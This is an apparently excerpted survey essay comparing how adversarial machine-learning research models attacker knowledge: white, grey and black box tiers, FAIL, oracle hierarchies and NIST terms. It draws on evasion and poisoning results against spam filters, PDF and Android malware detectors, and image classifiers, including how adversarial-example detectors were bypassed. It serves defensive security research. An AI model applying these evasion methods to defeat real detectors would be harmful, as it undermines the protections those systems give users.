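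The same goes for the data. Anyone attacking a classifier that tells animals apart knows that it learned from pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli therefore wrote zero knowledge with a hat on every entry:

θ_ZK = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

By contrast, the least informed attackers in the Android study have an empty knowledge vector. The zero-knowledge attacker may train a surrogate on features she chooses, refine it using the classifier's outputs, and check whether disguised files that fool the surrogate also fool the classifier. She may also skip the surrogate and search using only queries.

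Biggio and Roli paired each tier with a name already in use. Perfect knowledge is white-box, limited knowledge is grey-box and zero knowledge is black-box. Other papers from 2017 use these names differently. The Flash study calls its limited-knowledge attacks black-box, even though the attacker knows the features and either the algorithm or the data.

### What changed under the same names

The perfect-knowledge attacker that Biggio and colleagues described in 2013 had the trained model but not the training data. By 2017, perfect knowledge meant knowing the training data, feature set, learning algorithm and trained parameters (D, X, f, w), so under a strict reading the 2013 attacker would have limited knowledge.

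Adding the training data to what the attacker knows makes little difference for evasion, since she can already calculate the score of any file and can collect harmless examples for the density term elsewhere. The addition seems to come from the work on clustering and poisoning, where the attacker needs the data. A summary of the 2013 evasion paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) applies the new meaning retroactively, including the training data in what the perfect-knowledge attacker knows.

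The tuple leaves out feedback, the fifth item on the original list. It therefore describes an attacker who can send thousands of queries in the same way as one who can send none. One could defend the omission on the grounds that D, X, f and w are parts of the classifier, while feedback is a way of finding out about them. Biggio and Roli cover queries in the text instead. Their limited-knowledge attacker may use queries to label her surrogate data, and their zero-knowledge attacker depends on them.

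This moved some earlier work from limited to zero knowledge. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues treated queries as a feature of limited knowledge, whether the attacker used them to train a surrogate or to search directly for a good disguise, as in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*. *Wild Patterns* places that kind of search under zero knowledge and cites examples, including Lowd and Meek's, as pioneering black-box work.

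The entry for the trained model, w, largely follows from the other three, which is why w has a hat in every limited-knowledge tuple in the table that includes it.

The link can be weaker for neural networks. For Magika, a single substitute model was a much poorer guide than the real weights. An attacker can also have w but lack another entry on the list. Liang and colleagues, for example, had w for Chrome's phishing filter but at first lacked the names of its features.

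### The earlier attackers in the new notation

The next table compares the attackers from earlier sections on the four entries and feedback. The last column gives the closest tier in *Wild Patterns*.

| Attacker | Data D | Features X | Algorithm f | Parameters w | Feedback | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues' spammer | Not needed | Known | Known | Known | Not needed | Perfect, without D |
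| Lowd and Meek's spammer (*Adversarial Learning*) | Unknown | Known | Knows that the filter is linear | Unknown | Labels, as many as he likes | Zero |
| Smutz and Stavrou's attacker | Averages and spreads of six features in harmless files | The six most important | Not needed | Ranking of the six features | None | Limited |
| 2013 perfect knowledge | Unknown | Known | Known | Known | Not needed | Perfect, without D |
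| 2013 limited knowledge | Surrogate | Known | Known | Estimated | Labels for 100 files, or none | Limited, surrogate data |
| F | Surrogate | 135 of 202 | Unknown | Estimated | None during the attack | Limited, surrogate learner |
| FC | Surrogate | 135 of 202 | Known | Estimated | None during the attack | Limited, surrogate data |
| FT | All but one file | 135 of 202 | Unknown | Estimated | None during the attack | Limited, surrogate learner with real data |
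| FTC | All but one file | 135 of 202 | Known | Near copy | None during the attack | Between limited and perfect |
| EvadeML | Three harmless PDFs to take parts from | Rough idea | Unknown | Unknown | Exact scores | Zero |

Lowd and Meek's spammer and EvadeML are both in the table's zero-knowledge row, but the spammer knows every feature and can submit any combination of feature values. A strict use of Biggio and Roli's notation would give him X without a hat, meaning full knowledge of the features, so he would not have zero knowledge. The table puts him in that row because he relies on queries and because *Wild Patterns* groups his attack with the black-box ones.

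Even EvadeML's attacker has a rough idea of the features, which fits Biggio and Roli's point that this knowledge is never completely absent.

Smutz and Stavrou's attacker is the hardest to write as a tuple. In most limited-knowledge attacks, the attacker gets ŵ by training a surrogate. Smutz and Stavrou's attacker doesn't train one. His knowledge comes from the real forest and the real training files, but it covers only six features. He would be written with D̂ and ŵ, the same symbols used for an attacker who has a large collection of somewhat different files and a whole classifier trained on them.

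The FTC attacker formally has only ŵ, an estimate of the classifier's parameters, but his copy scored the finished mimicry files almost exactly as PDFrate did, so treating him as having perfect knowledge would be only slightly wrong.

### Zero knowledge of a detector

In 2017 the word "zero" also acquired a different meaning. It comes from work on adversarial examples, inputs (often images) that an attacker has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. Networks that classify such images correctly had proved hard to build, so several groups proposed detectors that would recognise and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three attackers:

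- With zero knowledge, the attacker creates her images using the unprotected network and doesn't know that there is a detector.
- With perfect knowledge, she knows about the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool the network and the detector together.
- With limited knowledge, she knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

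Carlini and Wagner credit the three tiers to Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper, which defines only perfect and limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's tiers are instead based on what the attacker knows about the added defence. When the network and the detector are separate, even the limited-knowledge attacker has full access to the network.

The tiers also set the order of the tests. The zero-knowledge attack comes first. A detector should easily catch an attacker who doesn't know it exists, and if it can't, there is no point in testing it further. The perfect-knowledge attack comes next. The limited-knowledge attack, which Carlini and Wagner call black-box, is worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded. Otherwise, they consider its result certain in advance.

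Grosse and colleagues had proposed training a network, creating adversarial examples against it, and then training a second network with an extra class for such examples. In one test, Carlini and Wagner built this defence for images of handwritten digits. When they created new adversarial examples using the first network, the second one recognised 98.5% of them as adversarial and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded. They then ran the same attack directly on the second network, and it succeeded every time. The average distance from the original image rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

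Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Perfect-knowledge attacks evaded all ten. Five of the detectors provided no extra robustness, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

#### One attacker, two labels

Suppose the owner of the six-word filter adds a detector that blocks any message if the filter counts at least half of its words as harmless. An attacker knows the filter's training mail, features, algorithm and weights, but doesn't know about the detector. She adds "meeting" and "thesis" to "cheap mortgage". The filter scores the message 0.8, which is low enough to pass, but the detector blocks it because two of its four words are harmless.

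This attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter in Biggio and Roli's sense, but she has zero knowledge in Carlini and Wagner's sense because she doesn't know about the detector.

If she learns the detector's rule, she can add a word the filter has no weight for, such as "today". The score stays at 0.8 and only two words in five are now harmless, so the message gets through. She has perfect knowledge in both senses. An attacker with limited knowledge in Carlini and Wagner's sense might know that the owner learned the cut-off from a collection of mail, but not what the cut-off is. She could train a detector on her own mail and get a cut-off of 40%. She would then add two neutral words, one more than necessary, and also get through.

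An attacker can also have zero knowledge in Biggio and Roli's sense but not in Carlini and Wagner's, if she knows nothing specific about the filter or the detector but can send messages and see which ones arrive. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker works on the unprotected system, while the answers this attacker gets already include the detector's decisions. She will therefore keep changing her message until it passes both the filter and the detector, without learning that there are two.

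The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 game similarly had perfect knowledge of the ordinary filter he planned for and zero knowledge, in the later sense, of the adversary-aware filter that received his spam.

Treating the classifier and its defence as a single system removes part of the disagreement. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker on Grosse and colleagues' defence knows the features, which are pixels, but attacks a network other than the one in use. The network she attacks is therefore a surrogate learner, and she has limited knowledge of the whole system. This description omits that she doesn't realise she is using a surrogate, so she has no reason to add a safety margin or to look for anything else.

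#### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

Carlini and Wagner also describe an attacker who doesn't know about a defence as "oblivious" to it, which is the same as their zero-knowledge attacker. They call the perfect-knowledge attack "adaptive" because the attacker designs it for the particular defence. Their limited-knowledge attacker adapts too, since she trains a copy of the detector she doesn't have and designs her attack around the copy.

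Knowing the detector doesn't guarantee a good adaptive attack. The attacker has to turn "fool the network and the detector" into a single quantity that gradient descent can minimise, a loss function. Gong and colleagues had proposed a separate detector whose score is positive when it considers an image adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the network by inventing an extra class with the score

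(detector's score + 1) × highest score among the ordinary classes

If the highest ordinary score is 10 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class scores 15, so the combined system treats the image as adversarial. If the detector's score is −0.3, the extra class scores only 7, and the system assigns the image to the ordinary class. The attacker can then run a standard attack on the combination as if it were one network, and on the handwritten digits this worked every time. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious choice of loss function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

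## Do three tiers describe an attacker well enough?

Biggio and Roli use the single term "limited knowledge" for every attacker between one who knows the whole system and one who has only substitutes for it. Some of these attackers have little in common.

### Fourteen kinds of limited knowledge

Their notation has four entries: the training data D, the features X, the algorithm f and the parameters w. If an attacker either knows or approximates each entry, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible attackers:

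| Entries known | Number of attackers | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Perfect |
| 3 | 4 | Limited |
| 2 | 6 | Limited |
| 1 | 4 | Limited |
| 0 | 1 | Zero |

Fourteen of the 16 fall in the middle tier. Biggio and Roli write out only two of them, and both know the features.

The width of the tier would matter less if we could rank the attackers inside it. One attacker clearly knows more than another if she knows everything he knows and something else. But suppose one spammer has the six-word filter's real training mail but doesn't know its algorithm, while another knows the algorithm but has only office mail. Each knows something the other doesn't, so the list ranks neither above the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked.

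Among the 14 middle-tier attackers, 55 of the 91 possible pairs (60%) have no ranking. In a ranked pair, each of the four entries is known to both attackers, to the stronger one only, or to neither, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. The two attackers are identical in 16 of these, which leaves 65 ranked pairs. Of those, 29 include the perfect- or zero-knowledge attacker, so 36 lie within the middle tier.

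The share of pairs with no ranking is still 60% without w, which a defender of the tiers could say inflates the count because it largely follows from the other three entries. Dropping w leaves eight attackers, six of them in the middle tier, and nine of the 15 pairs among those six have no ranking.

Another reply is to rank attackers by their results, but the ranking might change from one test to another. In the PDFrate test, attackers with the real data and the wrong algorithm did better than attackers with the right algorithm but not the real data. That result covers only one detector and the attacks that Šrndić and Laskov tried on it.

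### Adding what the attacker can change

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, complained that researchers used the usual labels inconsistently. One paper's black-box attacker knew all the target's features, while another's had only the raw files. They also pointed out that a commercial malware detector might have a publicly known design, private training data, and a mixture of known and secret features. A single label is a poor description of what someone attacking such a detector knows.

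Their FAIL model describes the attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: which features she knows.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm she uses for her own copy of the classifier.
- Instances: which labelled training examples she has.
- Leverage: which features she can change.

Each dimension can vary by degrees. The first is the set of features the attacker knows, and the last, leverage, is the set she can change. These can differ. A spammer may know that a filter looks at the time a message arrives without being able to control it. Leverage is part of the attacker's capability, which Biggio and colleagues also described separately from her knowledge. The tier names describe only knowledge, so two attackers with perfect knowledge may differ greatly in what they can do.

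Suciu and colleagues tested this with a known evasion attack on a neural network that classified handwritten digits. In each test, the attacker altered 100 images to fool her own copy of the network, and the researchers then tried the same images on the target:

| Attacker | Success on her copy | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything, can change any pixel | 80% | 80% |
| Trained her copy on cropped images (two sizes of crop) | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
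| Her copy has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Her copy has half as many neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| Has 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Knows everything, can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Knows everything, can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Knows everything, can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

The attackers with limited knowledge succeeded between 3% and 20% of the time. An attacker with all the training images but the wrong network design succeeded 10% or 20% of the time, depending on which design they chose. An attacker with the right design but only part of the data succeeded 18% of the time. So even against a single target, we can't say in general which of these two kinds of attacker is stronger.

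Leverage mattered just as much. An attacker who knew everything but could change only 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time, less often than most attackers who knew less but could change any pixel. Ranking these attackers by tier alone would have put them in the wrong order.

#### Does hiding features work best?

The cropped images gave the attacker the worst results, and Suciu and colleagues concluded that hiding features was the most promising defence. Limited knowledge of the features also hurt the attacker most in their poisoning attack on Drebin, the Android malware detector. In this attack, she adds altered harmless apps to the training data so that the detector will miss one particular malicious app. With full knowledge, she succeeded 50% of the time. Her success rate fell to 33% when she used the wrong learning algorithm, and to 35% when she used the right algorithm with the wrong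 settings. It was 12% when she knew 60% of the features and 3% when she knew 20%.

These experiments include the comparison that the PDFrate test lacked, and they support Šrndić and Laskov's view that knowing the features helps an attacker most. They don't settle the matter, because there is no common unit for measuring how much knowledge an attacker lacks. Hiding 40% of Drebin's features may handicap an attacker more than changing a setting of its algorithm.

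Suciu and colleagues' attackers also had no feedback from the target. FAIL has no dimension for feedback, and they list the maximum number of queries as a limit on the attacker's budget. REPLICANT's attacker, who could send up to 20 queries, often succeeded with a surrogate that used different features. Suciu and colleagues note that an earlier attack on neural networks had succeeded over 80% of the time. They attribute this to how its attacker generated her training images, which made her copy closer to the target. She got the labels for these images by querying the target.

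#### Can knowing more make things worse?

Suciu and colleagues also reported that success "may not be monotonic", meaning that an attacker who knows more may do worse. In their example, a poisoning attack on an image classifier would have worked on 76% of the target images for an attacker with 70% of the training data, but on 74% for an attacker with all of it.

With 100 target images, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. The attacker with full knowledge expected to succeed 78% of the time but succeeded 70% of the time, or 74% if she also launched the attacks she expected to fail. Suciu and colleagues traced this gap between expected and actual success to randomness in the training software.

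An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge and use the other attacker's method, so if she does worse, she has chosen a worse attack. A designer can therefore still conclude from the partial order that an attacker who knows more can do at least as well, provided she finds the best attack and has the same abilities.

### What a known entry leaves unsaid

The symbol D̂ stands for any surrogate data, however well they match the real training data. It covers both Biggio and colleagues' surrogate files from 2013 and those in the PDFrate test, where an SVM trained on the surrogate files correctly classified only 61% of the real training files.

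The zero-knowledge tier has this problem too, even though it contains only one of the 16 attackers. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), examined 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They separated them by four questions:

- Can the attacker query the target before she sends her final input?
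- Does the target return a label, scores for its top few classes, or scores for all of them?
- How good is the data she starts with?
- How much of it does she have?

They also recorded whether the attacker could download pretrained models. An attacker may have no way to query a malware filter that protects someone else's computer. Or she may have the classifier on her own machine, inside protected hardware, where she can query it as often as she likes but never see the weights.

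These differences have led researchers to wrong conclusions. Some compared a new attack with an older one that had less information, and credited the improvement to the new method. When Suya and colleagues let one such older attack use surrogate models, the newer paper's claim to be better no longer held.

They also built an attack for the case where the target returns scores for its top few classes. It beat all earlier attacks for that case but did worse than existing attacks that used only the label, even though the scores include the label and so give the attacker more information. This is probably because researchers had put much more work into label-only attacks.

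The tiers also leave out computing power. Researchers usually compare attacks that transfer from a surrogate by giving each the same number of optimisation steps, but a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. When Suya and colleagues gave every attack the same amount of time, some ran more steps and succeeded more often. Nasr and colleagues' attacker used computing power to make up for not having Magika's weights.

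Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, replaced the yes-or-no entries with levels, building on the work of Laskov, Huang and their colleagues:

| Element | Levels |
|---|---|
| Training data | No access, can read, can write |
| Feature set | None, partial, full |
| Trained model | None, partial, full |
| Feedback | None, limited, unlimited |
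| Manipulation | Changes real traffic, or changes the feature values directly |

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 possible attackers. The last row separates attacks on real inputs from attacks on lists of numbers. Smutz and Stavrou's attack on PDFrate worked far better on lists of numbers than on real files, although the attacker knew the same things in both cases.

Apruzzese and colleagues asked which attackers a defender is likely to face. They argue that an intrusion detector is one of the best-protected parts of a network, and that an attacker who could read its model would already control the defences. They also doubt that anyone could send it unlimited test traffic unnoticed. They worry that studies which assume attackers this capable will lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems or reject machine learning altogether.

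This is a good objection to treating the perfect-knowledge attacker as typical, but a designer can test against such an attacker without expecting one in practice. The objection is also weaker for detectors that an attacker can inspect. A spam filter may run on the user's own computer with public code, and Liang and colleagues read the weights of Chrome's phishing filter from the memory of a running program.

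### Ordering information by what it reveals

In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) tried to describe an attacker's knowledge in detail while still ranking attackers. They represent each piece of knowledge as an "information extraction oracle", an imaginary machine that supplies it on request. For example, one oracle returns the model's weights, and another returns the target's label for an image. An oracle can also track how many queries the attacker has left.

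Roughly, one oracle dominates another if the attacker can work out the second one's answers from the first one's in a reasonable time. With the weights, she can calculate the scores for any image, and from the scores she can read off the label, but a label doesn't reveal the scores. If neither of two oracles dominates the other, the attacker may hold both, and the combination dominates each of them.

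Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw these relations as Hasse diagrams, in which lines connect each item to the ones directly above and below it. They draw one for each of four categories:

- Model: the weights, the exact design or a list of possible designs, and query access to scores or labels.
- Data: the real training data, other data from the same distribution, and data from elsewhere.
- Training: the whole training procedure, or partial facts about it.
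- Defence: full knowledge of any added defence, knowledge of its type but not its settings, or a list of possible defences.

This notation puts the 2013 surrogate files and the PDFrate surrogate files in different data categories, whereas the hat on D doesn't distinguish them. It also separates not knowing the classifier from not knowing the defence, both of which had come to be called "zero knowledge".

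But the framework treats all data from elsewhere as one category, however closely it resembles the real data. Its order compares what the oracles answer, so the number of remaining queries doesn't affect it. It has no category for computing power. It also has none for features, presumably because an image classifier's features are its pixels, which nobody can hide. Someone using the framework for PDFrate would have to add a category for them.

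#### What they found

Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers on image attacks, mostly from 2022 or later, and narrowed them to 20. They then compared the published results of attacks on two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Since a weak classifier makes any attack look good, they scored attacks by

score = (attack success rate)² − (error rate on unchanged images)²

An attack that succeeds 97.3% of the time against a classifier that already gets 13.1% of images wrong scores 0.930.

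Against undefended classifiers on ImageNet, an attack that used only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, one that used only scores 98.5%, and attacks that used the weights between 95.6% and 100%. Tests on undefended classifiers of this kind can't show how much knowing the weights helps an attacker, because an attacker who sees only labels almost always succeeds.

The details mattered more for attacks that relied on transfer from a surrogate. The best of these had the real training data and knew parts of the training procedure. It succeeded 92.6% of the time on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, about 7 points below the best attack that used the weights. Another transfer attack, which used only data from elsewhere, succeeded 47.2% of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that information about the training data is critical when the attacker lacks the weights and adds little when she has them.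 But the second attack had a different target, a custom-built classifier, and they treat its result as unreliable.

The results also suggest that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, even against defended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack scored 0.167 on average, while two attacks that used the weights scored 0.163 and 0.160. However, the attacks faced different defended classifiers. The transfer attack's five targets all had adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images, but the fifth had a different version of it from the other four. The attack raised the error rate of those four to between 41% and 52%, but that of the fifth only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The averages therefore don't show that knowing the weights is of little use against a good defence.

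One of Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparisons shows a limit of every notation in this section, which is that even a complete list of what the attacker knows doesn't determine how well she will do. Two transfer attacks on ImageNet, LGV and BIA, used exactly the same information: a list of possible model designs, the training data and the training procedure. Against the Inception-v3 network, LGV succeeded 45.4% of the time and BIA 85.8%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suspect the difference arose because BIA was a better algorithm and because the attacks were allowed to change the images by different amounts.

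They also found that most transfer attacks relied on the target's training procedure, an assumption the papers didn't state. This is easy to overlook when a paper describes its attacker only as "black-box".

### What people use now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference intended to standardize the vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, keeps three levels of attacker knowledge for systems that make predictions, such as spam filters and malware detectors.

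- A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data, the model's design and its settings. She also knows about any added defences.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it.
- Grey-box covers everything in between, and for finer distinctions they refer the reader to FAIL.

They list query access among the attacker's capabilities, so their three levels of knowledge still don't record how many queries she has.

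One of their examples of a grey-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Another common grey-box assumption is that the attacker knows the features and has data from the same distribution. The first description fits the perfect-knowledge attacker in Biggio and colleagues' 2013 experiment, and the second fits the limited-knowledge attacker. That experiment, the first to compare two levels of knowledge, would now be a comparison of two grey-box attackers.

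The NIST report has no matching section on attacker knowledge for generative AI systems such as chatbots. It classifies attacks on these systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals and capabilities. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a catalogue of policy documents, still listed the March 2025 edition when its staff updated the entry in May 2026.

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) presents three scenarios for attacks on a car's internal network and a table of what the attacker has in each. In the first two, the attacker has all the detector's training data, but in the second she must also train a substitute model. In the third, she must train the substitute on similar data that she collected independently. McFadden and colleagues' 2026 study of Android malware tested every pairing of 42 substitute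 models with 42 targets, so it didn't need tiers. Neither the NIST report nor these two studies rely on a label alone for the middle cases, though three works can't show what the whole field does.

Like "zero knowledge", the word "oracle" now means different things in different papers. In the car study, it means the substitute model. Apruzzese and colleagues use it for feedback from the target, and Suciu and colleagues use it for whoever labels the training data, such as an antivirus service. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use it for any source of information.

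### Why the tiers survive

Having only three tiers keeps testing practical. Evaluators won't run 162 tests on a new spam filter, but they can run two or three well-chosen ones, and Carlini and Wagner's order of testing often makes the limited-knowledge test unnecessary.

The top tier is also useful for testing a system against the worst case, which Vassilev and colleagues give as the main reason to study white-box attacks. A designer who assumes the attacker lacks some knowledge has to guess what a real attacker could find out, and if she underestimates this, the test is too easy. Assuming perfect knowledge removes the need to guess, which is also the appeal of Kerckhoffs's principle.

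The result is the worst case only if the tester also finds the best attack. In Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack on images, an attacker who could change only 75% of each image succeeded 78% of the time, while one who could change all of it succeeded 70% of the time. The second attacker could have made the same changes as the first, so the 70% result was not that attacker's worst case. The same problem arose in evasion, where Biggio and colleagues' neural networks seemed robust until the attacker added the density term.

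The tiers help readers compare studies, as long as each study also lists what its attacker has. Šrndić and Laskov's least informed attacker on PDFrate had limited knowledge, but so does an attacker with the real training data and an almost perfect copy of the classifier. A one-line list of what each attacker has is enough to distinguish them.
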